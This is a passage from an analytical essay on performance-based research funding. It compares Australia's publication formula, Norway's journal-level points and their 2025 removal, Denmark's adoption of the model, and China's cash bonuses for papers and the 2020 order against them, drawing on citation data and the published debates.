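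The United Kingdom had a similar dispute in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Leydesdorff (2017) argues in *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"* that the British decline was an artefact of two choices in how analysts counted papers. Fractional counting gave the country less credit as its scientists collaborated more with foreigners, and a fixed set of journals missed new areas of research. Neither choice can explain the Australian figures, because the bureau gave each country full credit for joint papers and used a set of journals that grew over time. More collaboration should have helped Australia, because the proportion of its university papers with a foreign coauthor rose from 12% in 1981 to 22% in 1992, and such papers received 15% more citations than average.

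The bureau also tried to explain citation impact with a statistical model of OECD countries, using research spending per head and the number of papers per researcher. Each extra paper per researcher went with an increase of 0.53 in relative citation impact. In Australia the number of papers per researcher fell from 0.434 in 1981 to 0.302 in 1990, so the predicted effect is

0.53 × (0.302 − 0.434) = −0.070.

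Changes in spending offset some of this and left a predicted fall of 0.050. The bureau thought this explained most of the decline, although the yearly figures fell by 0.098 between those two years, about twice as much. In its interpretation, a country that expands its research workforce quickly has to recruit less talented people, who publish less and receive fewer citations, so average impact is diluted by the added researchers rather than by added papers. The model also does not support the idea that publishing more lowers impact, since impact was higher where researchers published more. But it covers a mixed group of countries over a short period, and the bureau warned against relying on it too heavily.

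Finally, the bureau showed that the decline could have been an illusion caused by slower citation. It described the average number of citations that a paper has received v years after publication as

exp(α − β/v + φ/v²).

As v grows, the terms with β and φ shrink towards zero, so α alone determines how many citations a paper eventually receives, while β and φ determine how quickly it receives them. The bureau then raised β for Australian papers by 0.5% a year and left α unchanged. Papers from 1981 and 1994 would both eventually receive about 22 citations, and after 14 years they would have 14.7 and 14.3 respectively. Yet the measured relative impact would fall from 1.01 for papers published in 1981 to 0.84 for those published in 1993.

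The bureau did not think this likely and knew of no reason for Australian papers to be cited more slowly. The simulated decline also does not match the real one, which stopped after 1991 instead of becoming steeper. Still, the exercise shows why a longer series is valuable, since an analyst working in 1995 could not tell a paper that would never be cited much from one whose citations would come later.

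### The test of the tripled price

A clearer test came after Butler's data ended, when the amount a university received for each journal article tripled between 2000 and 2002. If paying by the paper had lowered the average impact of Australian research, paying three times as much should have lowered it further. Because articles take time to appear and gather citations, the effect should have been visible from about 2006.

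In the longer series, Van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the quality of Australian research had improved, contrary to the prediction of further decline. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018) discusses a study of the decade from 2006 to 2016, in which Australia's output of papers grew much faster than that of the United Kingdom (up 49%) or the United States (up 30%). The number of Australian academics grew by only a third, and the study reported similarly good results for citations. Publications remained in the formula throughout that decade.

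This makes a large harmful effect of the payment unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one, because impact might have risen even faster without the higher price. By the middle of the decade, universities were also preparing for the Research Quality Framework and its expert panels. If universities respond to policies before they take effect, as Butler argued, this plan could have encouraged better papers and hidden some of the harm done by the higher price, even though the government never carried it out.

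If prestige is a stronger incentive than money, as Hicks argued in 2012, the formula could have had its full effect in the 1990s, when publication counts began to affect reputations. A higher payment per publication would then have had little further effect. Part of Butler's account could therefore still be right, but it would be harder to test, because changes in the payment would not be evidence for or against it.

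### Which year to count from

Hicks's comment in the 2017 debate was about which year to measure a policy's effect from. Australia has at least four candidates: the first formula at the start of the 1990s, the first publication reports in 1993, the first payments for publications in 1995 and the higher price paid for them from 2001.

The choice of starting year can reverse the result. In the bureau's yearly figures, relative citation impact was 13% lower in 1993 than in 1988 but almost 1% higher than in 1991. A comparison that starts in 1988 therefore shows a decline, while one that starts in the early 1990s shows stability and then any later improvement. Since impact was unusually low when the formula was introduced, some recovery was likely whatever the government did. The bureau found a similar dip in the mid-1970s, from which Australia later recovered.

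This is a problem for Butler and also for van den Besselaar and colleagues, who have good reason to deny that the figures show a harmful effect. But an improvement after the policy began is not enough to support their suggestion that any effect was positive. Purnell cites research showing that Denmark's output and citation impact also declined in the 1980s and then improved for two decades relative to other developed countries. Most of that recovery took place before Denmark began paying universities by publication points, so Australia might also have recovered without its formula.

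The growth of the index also makes the figures for later years harder to interpret. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* accepts the figures for papers and citations but warns against attributing them to higher productivity alone, or crediting the funding system, because the database itself was expanding. This was a minor problem in the early 1990s. The Bureau of Industry Economics compared two editions of ISI's data and found that the count of Australian papers for 1993 differed by only 1.1%, so most of the growth it measured was real. Each later period would need the same check.

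### From a national policy to individual researchers

Gläser asked in a comment what publication data of this kind can establish, and Aagaard and Schneider discussed how such studies attribute cause and effect. The underlying problem is that a national formula affects papers only indirectly. It can lower a country's citation impact only if universities pass on the incentive and enough researchers change what they write or where they send it to alter the national average. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations and evaluation, calls this a macro-micro-macro link and argues that a study must make a convincing case for it, because other changes happen at the same time as the policy.

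Good evidence supports the first step in Australia. Woelert and McKenzie (2018), quoted by Abramo and colleagues, found that Australian universities overwhelmingly copied the main national funding indicators in their internal rules. Butler had described the same practice in the 1990s.

The evidence for the next step is weaker, because national totals cannot show whether the additional papers in low-ranked journals came from researchers who had previously written for better ones (displacement) or from new recruits and people who had previously published little (dilution). To distinguish between the two, a study would have to follow the same researchers from before 1993 until several years afterwards, and compare those whose departments passed on the payment with those whose departments did not. Neither Butler's quartiles nor a longer national series can do this. Comparing Australia with a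 country that used a different formula helps only a little, and *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* disputes the conclusions that others have drawn from Norway.

### Papers, journals and citations

The rise in volume is the best-supported part of Butler's account. Both sides agree that Australia's share of the world's papers grew, and the increase began when universities started to report their publications. An increase in papers with foreign coauthors inflated the count a little. Giving Australia half the credit for each of these papers would reduce the growth in university output between 1981 and 1992 by about 5%, and by less relative to other countries, which were also collaborating more. It is reasonable to think that the formula contributed to the growth of the 1990s, because hospitals and government laboratories, which it did not cover, had no similar turning point. How much it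 contributed is unknown, because the universities were going through other reforms at the time.

The shift towards less-cited journals also holds up, at least as a description. Butler compared papers from 1989–93 with papers from 1996–2000, so the timing is right, and an improvement in citations per article does not contradict the shift. In her 2017 reply, according to Purnell, Butler rejected the idea that a paper in a low-impact journal must be of low quality. That is sensible, but it also means that a move towards such journals does not prove that research became worse.

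The claim that payment lowered average impact is weak. Australia's average fell relative to the world, but nearly all of the fall in the bureau's yearly figures happened by 1991, and the longer series ends with an improvement. The formula may still have slowed the recovery by adding papers that few people cited. This would fit Butler's quartiles, but nobody in the debate established it.

The claim that total impact fell has the least support. A country's share of the world's citations is its share of papers multiplied by its relative citation impact. For Australia in 1988, this was 2.08% × 1.014, or 2.11%. By 1993 it had fallen to 1.93%, again before any payment. By the end of the 1990s, on Butler's own figures, Australia published nearly 2.8% of the world's papers. If its relative citation impact had not recovered at all from 0.88 by then, its share of citations would still have been about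 2.5%, higher than before the decline began.

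## Norway: points weighted by journal level, and their removal in 2025

Norway began paying universities for publications in 2006, using a formula designed to prevent the shift to weak journals that Butler had reported in Australia. An article in a leading journal earned three times as much as one elsewhere, and coauthors shared the credit. Norwegian output then rose steeply, while citations per paper stayed about the same. Researchers disagree about whether the design of the formula explains the difference from Australia. Norway ended these payments with its 2025 budget, and it is too early to tell how that has affected the universities' research.

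### How the points worked

Norway used to base universities' core funding on their past budgets and how much they taught. In the early 2000s the government wanted research to have its own part of the formula. *Kvalitet i vitenskapelig publisering* (2024), by the national publication committee (Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget), which oversees the indicator, describes two alternatives the government rejected. The government thought a British-style body to rank departments would be too bureaucratic. It also decided against giving more of the money to the research council, because universities would have had less freedom to set their own priorities.

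To count publications fairly, Norway built a national register of them together with the formula. Universities had never registered many of their publications, and the existing systems listed the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association under 21 different spellings. Some of the growth in registered publications after 2004 may simply reflect better records.

The formula sorts journals and book publishers into two levels. Level 1 includes all those that meet basic scholarly standards, such as peer review. Level 2 is for the leading ones in each field, which together may account for at most about a fifth of the field's publications. Without this limit, each field would have gained by moving more of its journals to level 2, because all fields competed for the same money. Researchers and institutions nominate journals, and committees for each field decide.

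The limit is hard to apply in some fields. According to Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget's *Referat fra møte 12. september 2025* (2025), the committee calculates the fifth from world output in fields that Scopus, another commercial index, covers well, and mostly from Norwegian researchers' publications in other fields. Scopus covers 95.5% of the listed journals in rheumatology but only 16.4% of those in Nordic studies.

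A journal article earns 1 point at level 1 and 3 points at level 2, and book chapters and books have their own rates. Under the original rule, an institution with a of a paper's n authors received

w × (a/n) points,

where w is 1 or 3 for an article. Suppose that an article has four authors, two in Oslo, one in Bergen and one abroad. At level 1, Oslo receives 0.5 points and Bergen 0.25, and the foreign author's quarter earns nothing. At level 2, Oslo receives 1.5 and Bergen 0.75. However many authors it has, the article never earns more than 1 or 3 points in total, so adding names cannot increase the national total much. Oslo could still gain a little by adding a third colleague, which would raise its share from two quarters to three fifths.

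The higher rate for level 2 weakens the incentive to write quick papers but does not always remove it. In the earlier example, a careful paper took 500 hours and a quick one 200. Suppose the careful paper has a probability p of appearing at level 2 and otherwise appears at level 1. It earns 1 + 2p points on average, so it brings more points per hour than the quick one only if

(1 + 2p)/500 > 1/200,

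which means that p must be above 0.75. With an even chance of reaching level 2, a researcher would still collect more points by writing quick papers. But researchers also value citations, and the payment would have to be much larger to change their behaviour. With an even chance of reaching level 2, the payment per point that makes quick papers the better choice rises from 5v to 15v, where v is again the value of a citation to the author.

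Publication points determined only about 2% of the sector's total funds, according to *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014). Publications affected budgets two years later, so those from 2013 counted towards 2015 budgets (USN, *Publication points and the Norwegian funding model*).

### The change to the splitting rule

The rule for dividing points disadvantaged fields where papers have many authors. Aagaard and colleagues found that the average humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points as the average professor of medicine, and thought the splitting of credit was the main reason. Because all fields drew on the same fund, the difference moved some money from medicine to the humanities.

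Norway later changed the rule in response to criticism that it penalised collaboration. *The new Norwegian incentive system for publication* (2016) argues that the new version was worse, because an institution could earn more credit by adding authors to a paper, and the gain was larger for papers that already had many authors.

The new rule is more generous than the original, so point totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable. In a paper for its research committee, the University of Bergen reports that its staff accounted for 1,256 author shares in 2025, with each publication divided equally among its authors, and that 27% of these shares were at level 2 (UiB, 2026). If all the publications were journal articles, the original rule would have given Bergen about 1,930 points, but the university received 3,104.

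### What the 2014 evaluation found

The Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions commissioned the evaluation from a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark. Aagaard and colleagues analysed publications and citations, sent a survey to nearly 10,000 researchers (34% responded), surveyed managers and did case studies at four institutions. They also examined whether the indicator had caused the kind of harm reported in Australia.

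| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Total publication points, 2004–2012 | +82% |
| Papers in the Web of Science, 2004–2012 | +69% |
| Researchers with at least one publication in the year, 2004–2012 | almost tripled |
| Research and development staff, 2005–2012 | about +21% |
| Level 1 publications per publishing researcher | +20% |
| Level 2 publications per publishing researcher | +10% |
| Points per publishing researcher | −9% |

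*From Aagaard and colleagues.*

Dividing the growth in output by the growth in staff gives about 40% more indexed papers and about 50% more points per staff member. Coauthorship can inflate the number of indexed papers per researcher, but it has little effect on points because coauthors share them. Better registration can inflate points, but it does not affect the number of papers indexed in the Web of Science. Since both measures rose considerably, neither problem is likely to explain all of the growth.

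The increase in publishing researchers is harder to interpret. Total points should equal the number of publishing researchers multiplied by their average points, so if the total rose by 82% and the average fell by 9%, the number of researchers should have doubled (1.82/0.91 = 2.0), not almost tripled. The count of researchers may cover a wider group than the points total, because Norway extended the register to hospitals and research institutes in 2008. More coauthors per paper would also increase the number of people with at least one publication. But even a doubling would be much more than the growth in staff, which supports the conclusion that output grew most among people who had previously published little.

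Large universities' share of publication points fell, and some money moved to smaller institutions. Departments where publishing had previously played a minor role also gave the indicator more weight. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that the indicator had less effect at research-intensive universities, which already paid close attention to publishing.

Norway's citation impact was low by international standards when the indicator began, and it stayed fairly stable. The evaluation found no general shift to weaker journals and no sign of "salami publishing", in which researchers divide one study into several small papers. Researchers in the humanities and social sciences moved moderately away from publishing in Norwegian, although the number of publications in Norwegian still rose.

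Because average impact stayed about the same while indexed papers increased by 69%, total impact must have risen by a similar amount. Norway therefore fits the common summary only if impact means citations per paper. The average also wasn't substantially diluted, even though many of the additional papers probably came from researchers with little publishing experience. Established researchers may have improved enough to offset weaker papers from newcomers, but a national average isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

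Aagaard and colleagues doubted that the indicator was ever really meant to improve quality. Its designers introduced the two levels mainly to prevent harm, and a scheme intended to encourage the best possible research would probably have looked different. Many researchers wanted a third level for the most prestigious journals, but Aagaard and colleagues advised against it because many researchers already found the way level 2 journals were chosen opaque and open to special interests.

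### How much growth did the indicator cause?

The evaluation concluded that the indicator had most likely contributed to the growth in output, but did not estimate by how much. The number of Norwegian papers in the Web of Science was already increasing before the indicator was introduced, and research budgets rose sharply during the same years. Aagaard and colleagues thought the extra resources could explain only part of the growth, since publication points rose considerably faster than resources did.

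That comparison leaves out other possible causes. Researchers in many countries were under growing pressure to publish, and the Web of Science was adding journals.

Output also kept growing at a fairly steady rate while the value of a point fell significantly. If the fund had stayed the same size, an 82% increase in points would have cut the value of each one by 45%. If researchers were responding to the money, growth should have slowed. Either the indicator contributed little to the growth, or it raised output in a way that did not depend on the size of the payment.

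The evaluation offers some support for the second explanation. The indicator's designers had warned against using it to judge individual researchers, but managers set targets for points per researcher, published comparisons and considered points when allocating research resources. The financial incentive usually weakened as it passed down through an institution, yet the overall pressure on researchers was often quite strong. This fits Hicks's view that competition for prestige can matter more than money.

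Aagaard and colleagues also warned that national statistics could miss some kinds of harm. Researchers who felt torn between professional standards and the points system might enjoy their work less without publishing differently. Harmful changes in behaviour might take longer to appear, especially among younger researchers who had never worked under another system.

### The comparison with Australia

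Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared these results with Butler's account of Australia. Output rose in both countries after the government began to pay for publications, but impact remained stable in Norway, and they found no sign that researchers had deliberately moved to the lowest-impact journals. They concluded that Norway's experience with graded payment differed from Australia's, and they considered this important because other European countries were adopting the Norwegian model.

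Van den Besselaar and Sandström objected the following year in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*. They took the comparison to mean that the Norwegian model performed better than the Australian one, and argued that the article's own evidence contradicted this. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch answered in the same issue with a one-page *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström* (2017).

The comparison with Australia depends heavily on Butler's account. If Australia's average impact fell mainly before the government paid for publications, as the yearly figures indicate, then its ungraded formula did not cause most of the fall, and the comparison does not show that Norway's graded formula prevented a similar one. If the 2017 reanalysis is also right that Australian impact later improved, then Australia did better with a flat rate than Norway did with a graded one. That would not show that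 flat payments are better, since Australia might have recovered anyway.

The evidence about journals supports the Norwegian design better, because Norway had no shift towards less-cited journals like the one Butler found. One would expect a higher payment for level 2 to prevent such a shift. But publishing researchers in Norway increased their level 1 output more than their level 2 output, so the higher payment did not noticeably move them towards the leading journals.

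The two countries differed in other ways besides the grading of payments. Norway split credit among authors, began a decade later and started from a lower level of output and impact, which gave it more room to grow. Norway is less likely to have avoided harm because it paid less, since publications determined about 2% of funding there, but only about 0.6% of the general operating grant in Australia in 1996, plus a small part of the postgraduate awards.

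With only one country of each kind, nobody can tell which difference mattered. A stronger test would compare similar universities or fields within one country, some with a graded payment and others with a flat one.

### Denmark's version

Denmark adopted the model in 2009, before there was much evidence of how it worked in Norway. The government had first wanted independent panels to assess the universities and then considered a much more complicated set of indicators. According to Schneider, some of those involved supported the Norwegian model because they expected it to do the least damage. Unlike Norway, which had wanted more international publishing, Denmark had no clear goal for changing how its researchers published.

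Danish universities competed for points only within broad fields, such as health or the humanities, so a point could be worth more in one field than in another. The money distributed this way grew from about 1% of core funding in 2010 to about 6% in 2018.

The Technical University of Denmark was the most persistent critic. It argued that Denmark, unlike Norway, already had a highly international research system and ranked among the top countries for citation impact. It said that rewarding more papers would risk that position for a marginal gain, and that the government should reward impact instead. The university also believed it was losing money under the points system.

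Schneider tested this last claim with science and technology publications from 2009. The university produced 27.5% of the publications and received 30.1% of the points, a better ratio than any other large Danish university had. It would have gained even more from a system based on citations, since it had 28.7% of the indexed papers and 34.8% of the citations. Aalborg University's share would have fallen from 12.7% of the points to 6.6% of the citations, because 41% of its publications were book chapters and conference papers, which Schneider's citation data did not cover.

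These figures show that the technical university was wrong about its own losses, but they don't test its main objection, that paying for points would make Danish research worse. That depends on how researchers behave over time, and Schneider examined only who would gain from each system in a single year, at the start of the scheme. By early 2022 Denmark had decided to stop rewarding publications, amid complaints that the system had put numbers ahead of quality.

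### The end of payments to Norwegian universities

In 2023 the Norwegian government proposed removing publication points from the funding of universities and colleges. The change took effect with the 2025 budget, according to *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024), an announcement by Kanalregisteret, the official register of journals and publishers. Because payment came two years after publication, work published in 2022 was the last to earn money under the normal schedule. Hospitals and independent research institutes still receive funding for publication points.

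Universities must also continue to report their publications. In 2024 the national publication committee recommended keeping a system much like the existing one, and all but one member favoured two levels. The committee estimated that simplifying reporting could save institutions up to 30% of the time they spent on it, equal to about 47 full-time jobs. Several of those it consulted worried that universities would report less carefully once funding no longer depended on it.

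National output has probably not changed dramatically so far. UiB (2026) compared 2025 output at the four largest universities with earlier years.

| University | Papers, 2024 to 2025 | Points, 2024 to 2025 | Papers, 2015 to 2025 | Points per academic position, 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | stable | +4% | +19% | +3% |
| Norwegian University of Science and Technology | −3% | −2% | +31% | +5% |
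| Bergen | −2% | −3% | +10% | −7% |
| Tromsø | +1% | +5% | +15% | +2% |

*From UiB.*

The previous year had been weaker. According to preliminary figures from UiB (2025), papers fell by 3% at Bergen and Oslo and by 5% at Tromsø between 2023 and 2024. These four universities do not represent the whole sector, because the smaller institutions together increased their share of points again in 2025. Bergen's 3,104 points were 11% of the sector's total, which implies roughly 28,000 points nationally, but the 11% is too heavily rounded for this estimate to show a change of a few percent from one year to the next.

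The declines at Bergen and elsewhere are weak evidence about the effect of removing payments. Most papers from 2023 and 2024 came from research that began before the government announced the change. Bergen's points per academic position fell from 1.61 in 2021 to 1.41 in 2022, when publications still earned money, and were almost the same in 2025, at 1.40. The number of papers changed little from before the pandemic, but Bergen's researchers contributed a smaller share of each one. The university lists several possible causes, including more coauthors, the pandemic, debates about quantity and quality, and its own finances.

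Money was also getting tighter across the sector. Haugen, Holme and Rabben (2025) report in *Tilstandsrapport for høyere utdanning 2025* that price-adjusted spending on research and development at universities and colleges fell from 28.0 billion kroner in 2019 to 26.5 billion in 2023. In 2024 state institutions had 2.6% fewer staff than the year before, and the number of postdoctoral researchers across the sector fell by 8%. These cuts could reduce output for several years, whatever the funding formula.

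Another problem with the 2025 figures is that Norway replaced its reporting system that year. This delayed the publication statistics, and UiB's early figures were preliminary. If registered publications fall but the number of papers in the Web of Science does not, the cause is more likely to be poorer reporting than less research.

The removal could still provide a better test than the introduction did. Hospitals and institutes still earn money for points and use the same register as universities, so researchers can compare the two groups' trends before and after 2023. The comparison will be imperfect because hospitals and institutes write many papers jointly with universities and have different budgets. Research begun after the announcement probably won't make up most of universities' output until the second half of the 2020s, and its citations will take another two or three years to accumulate.

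Such a test would show the effect of the money more than the effect of the counting, because the education ministry compares institutions by their points per academic position and universities still receive detailed statistics on their own publications. If publishing continues as before, the payments may have been unnecessary, or researchers may still be responding to the points.

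## China: cash bonuses to authors and the 2020 order against them

Chinese universities paid authors directly for papers, whereas Australia and Norway paid universities. Some authors received several years' salary for a single article. The practice began around 1990 and spread across the country until the government ordered universities to stop in February 2020. China's output of indexed papers grew quickly before and after the order, and its citation impact also rose, so China does not fit the pattern of rising volume without rising impact. This tells us little about the effect of the bonuses, because much else was changing in Chinese science at the same time. Most bonuses were also larger for higher-ranked journals, so they are a poor test of paying for publication counts.

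### From Nanjing to the rest of the country

The physics department at Nanjing University was the first to pay authors bonuses for papers. According to Quan and colleagues, it paid US$25 for each paper in the Web of Science, and by the mid-1990s the rate was between $60 and $120. Nanjing published more indexed papers than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row in the 1990s, and others copied its methods.

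Nanjing's success is weak evidence for bonuses, because the university was also the first in China to evaluate research by counting indexed papers. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) describes how that practice also spread. Administrators wanted China to produce a larger share of the world's papers, and many researchers thought counts were fairer than peer review, which they believed depended on seniority and personal connections. Indexed papers became a requirement for doctorates, jobs, promotions and grants, so authors usually had several reasons to publish besides the bonus.

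The practice also extended to the humanities and social sciences. *The Impacts of Incentives for International Publications* reports that by 2016, 84 of 116 leading universities had formal schemes to reward international publications in these fields, mostly with money or credit towards promotion.

### What a paper was worth

In the policies that Quan and colleagues collected, the bonus for one paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. The largest sums were for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and some universities were willing to negotiate the amount.

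| Journal | All, 2008 | All, 2016 | Tier 1, 2016 | Tier 2, 2016 | Tier 3, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 | $38,846 | $53,823 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 | $2,704 | $4,113 | $5,488 |
| *JASIST* | $1,737 | $2,488 | $1,465 | $2,695 | $3,902 |
| *PLOS ONE* | $1,096 | $984 | $401 | $783 | $1,661 |
| *LIBRI* | $650 | $484 | $216 | $434 | $642 |

*Average bonus for the first author. JASIST is a leading journal of information science and LIBRI a low-ranked one. From Quan and colleagues.*

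Tier 1 is the 39 universities in Project 985, a government programme to create a Chinese equivalent of the American Ivy League. Tier 2 is another 73 universities in a broader programme, Project 211, and Tier 3 is the remaining 1,124. The averages for all universities cover only 40 universities that offered bonuses throughout the period. The figures by tier must come from a different set of universities, because no mix of the three tiers would produce all of those averages.

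Tier 3 universities paid the most, about four times as much as Tier 1 for a paper in *PLOS ONE*, although their budgets were roughly a twelfth the size of the others'. Quan and colleagues think Tier 3 universities needed publications more. A very large bonus for a *Nature* paper also costs a university little if its staff almost never publish there.

These bonuses were large compared with academic salaries. Quan and colleagues put the average professor's salary at about $8,600 a year and a new recruit's basic salary at $3,100, so the bonus for one paper in *JASIST* was most of a new recruit's basic salary for a year. The comparison is rough because the salaries come from a book published in 2012 and are adjusted for China's lower prices, while the bonuses are unadjusted figures from 2016.

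In 118 of the 168 policies, only the first author could claim the money. This weakens the incentive to add coauthors, since they bring no extra payment, but it also makes first authorship worth money.

The sample is less reliable for ordinary universities. Many institutions kept their policies confidential, so Quan and colleagues used documents they could find online or obtain from staff. The Tier 3 universities in their sample published an average of 290 international papers in 2014, compared with 136 for all Tier 3 universities. The sample also covers only the natural sciences, engineering and medicine.

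### Payments graded by journal

Flat rates were common in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when universities mainly wanted more indexed papers. From 2005, universities increasingly paid according to the journal's quartile, and by 2013 this was the usual method. Most of the remaining flat rates were at Tier 3 universities. The early years and the less prestigious universities therefore come closest to testing payment for volume alone.

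Nautilus' *Fame is Fortune in Sino-science* (2013) describes a simple graded formula that some institutions used:

bonus = 10,000 yuan × (1 + J),

where J is the journal's impact factor. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 1 earned 20,000 yuan, and a paper in one with an impact factor of 9 earned 100,000. Whether this favours careful work depends on the journals available. In the earlier example, a careful paper took two and a half times as many hours as a quick one, so it pays at least as well per hour only if

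1 + J(careful) ≥ 2.5 × (1 + J(quick)).

If the quick paper can appear in a journal with an impact factor of 0.5, the careful one needs a journal with an impact factor of at least 2.75. That is easy in biochemistry but hard in a low-citation field such as mathematics. The same formula could therefore encourage better papers in a biochemistry department and quicker ones in a mathematics department.

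Zhejiang University, whose price list The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) described, changed its rates several times.

| Journal | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, *Science* | $6,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| *PNAS* | $900 | $2,100 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| *JASIST* | $525 | $450 | $600 | $0 |
| *LIBRI* | $525 | $300 | $0 | $0 |

*Bonus for the first author at Zhejiang University. From Quan and colleagues.*

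In 2002 bonuses varied little among journals other than *Nature* and *Science*. A paper in *PNAS*, one of the most prestigious general science journals, earned only 1.7 times as much as one in the low-ranked *LIBRI*, less than the two and a half times that the careful paper in the example would need. By 2005 a *PNAS* paper earned seven times as much, and by 2010 a paper in *LIBRI* earned nothing.

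A change like this could serve as a natural experiment. If bonuses influence what researchers write, Zhejiang should have published fewer papers in low-ranked journals and more in better ones after 2005, compared with a similar university that kept its old rates. Quan and colleagues did not test whether bonuses changed output and left the question to later research. They do write that bonuses led to a "radical increase" in China's publications, but their data cover only the bonus amounts and cannot support that claim.

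They also cite several Chinese case studies, including Li and Zhong (2013), which found that bonuses could motivate researchers and increase their output of indexed papers. *SCI论文奖励制度对高校科技创新的促进作用*, a case study of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, argues that bonuses encourage researchers to do basic research and publish it at a high level. It recommends that universities also consider citations and differences between disciplines. But evidence from one university is weak without a comparison group. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan's 2011 study of submissions to *Science* compares whole countries, so it cannot show how universities with different bonuses fared.

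One case does look like displacement. Between 2004 and 2009, a professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, and collected more than half of all the bonuses the university paid. The professor's laboratory kept finding and reporting new crystal structures, which brought in money sooner than a long project would have. This is one extreme case, so it does not show how common such behaviour was.

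### More money, more papers

Between 1995 and 2013, China's spending on research and development grew from $5.2 billion to $177.7 billion, and its papers in the Web of Science grew from 13,134 to 232,070. Without adjusting for inflation, that is a fall from about 2.5 indexed papers per million dollars to 1.3. With spending growing that fast, output could have risen just as much without any bonuses. But the figures do not rule out an effect from the bonuses, because much research and development is not meant to lead to papers.

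Some of the growth came from a change in where researchers published. Shu and colleagues report that the number of papers in China's national journals started to fall in 2010, and that in 2019 Chinese researchers published more papers internationally than nationally for the first time. In a few fields, such as crystallography, some researchers had stopped writing for Chinese journals. The bonuses may explain this shift, since universities paid for indexed papers and almost nothing for others, but promotion rules gave researchers the same reason to switch.

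The government also supported selected universities through programmes such as Double First-Class. Yang, Shen and Qiao (2023), in *“双一流”建设对STEM学科科研产出的影响研究*, used a difference-in-differences design to study its first phase, from 2016 to 2020, comparing the change in disciplines it supported with the change in others. Output, academic influence and quality all rose overall, but the results varied by field. In engineering, average quality fell. In biology, influence and the proportion of high-quality papers rose significantly. In mathematics and physics, output rose but quality fell somewhat.

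Shu and colleagues note that publication and citation indicators were a key criterion for admission to the programme, so it gave universities a reason to publish as well as money, and its effects can't be attributed to funding alone. The study still makes it harder to credit bonuses with the growth of those years, and it shows that volume and quality can rise together in one field and diverge in another under the same policy.

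### Paper mills and the reasons for buying a paper

Critics of the bonuses often blame them for fraud. Paper mills are businesses that produce papers to order, often with invented data, and sell authorship. Shu and colleagues say misconduct in China has grown from individual cases to this commercial scale.

Retractions are a rough measure of the problem, since they also depend on how hard journals and outside critics look for it. Journals in the Web of Science retracted 2,061 papers in 2020, of which 490, or 24%, came from China and 122 from the United States. China's share of retractions had been higher than its share of papers since 2004. The two shares look close in 2020, when China published almost a quarter of the world's papers, but journals often retract papers years after publishing them, and China's share of papers was lower in those earlier years.

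Much of the known fraud comes from hospitals. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes. Of these, 756 came from China, and in 731 cases the Chinese authors worked at hospitals. The article names promotion and cash as motives for doctors.

Promotion was probably a stronger incentive than the bonus. In 2016 the average bonus for a paper in a low-ranked journal such as *LIBRI* was about $480, while an average professor earned about $5,500 a year more than a new recruit. Someone who buys a paper for the bonus profits only if it costs less than the bonus, but someone who needs it for a promotion can pay many times as much and still gain within a few years. A student who cannot graduate without a paper may pay even more. Hospital pay differs from these university salaries, but a permanent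 raise should be worth more than a small one-time payment there too. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that researchers who had found hundreds of suspicious papers with similar images and layouts thought they might have been produced to meet performance quotas, which fits this explanation.

Misconduct has also continued since the ban on bonuses. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a survey, published in 2024, in which 53.7% of the junior doctors surveyed at 17 hospitals in southwest China admitted to at least one form of research misconduct. It also reports that about 8,200 of 9,600 papers that the publisher Hindawi retracted had a coauthor in China. These figures suggest that removing bonuses was not enough to stop misconduct, but they don't show whether it became more or less common after 2020.

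Countries with bonuses differ from others in many ways, so a better test would compare authors within the same country. *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* matched each paper with duplicated images to papers by authors in the same country. It used a university's place in international rankings to explore the effects of cash incentives and pressure to publish. This method cannot separate the two effects, because a low-ranked university may pay larger bonuses and also demand more papers for promotion.

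### What the government ordered in 2020

The government had been trying for years to reduce the emphasis on indexed papers. The education ministry issued guidance for the social sciences and humanities in 2011, President Xi Jinping asked scientists in 2016 to publish more of their work in China, and in 2018 several ministries and academies told institutions not to misuse paper counts. Shu and colleagues found no significant change after any of these steps. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese researchers published important findings about the virus in foreign journals before many doctors in China had heard of them. Public anger followed, and in February 2020 the government issued two documents within two days.

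The science ministry published the first document, *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (2020), on 17 February. Its title refers to correcting the "papers only" approach to evaluation. The ministry barred universities and research institutes from tying bonuses to the number of papers or to impact factors. The education and science ministries jointly issued the second, *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (2020), on universities' use of the Science Citation Index (SCI). They told universities to abolish rewards to individuals and departments based directly on SCI indicators, which they defined to include citations, highly cited papers and impact factors as well as paper counts. The order therefore covered graded bonuses too.

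The order's wording on hiring, promotion and degrees was softer in places. Universities could not make SCI indicators a precondition for hiring or a direct basis for promotion, but peer reviewers could still consider the papers themselves. For degrees, the ministries wrote only that it was not appropriate to require a certain number of SCI papers or a certain impact factor. If degree and promotion requirements were the main reason people bought papers, the order was weakest on the requirements that most encouraged fraud.

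The science ministry still encouraged publication in leading international journals, in selected Chinese ones and at top conferences. For basic research, evaluators were to read a few representative works instead of counting every paper, with a limit of five for a project and 20 for a national laboratory in each evaluation period. In principle, at least a third of these works were to come from Chinese journals. The ministry's text applies this minimum only to the representative works, although Shu and colleagues describe it as applying to all of a researcher's papers.

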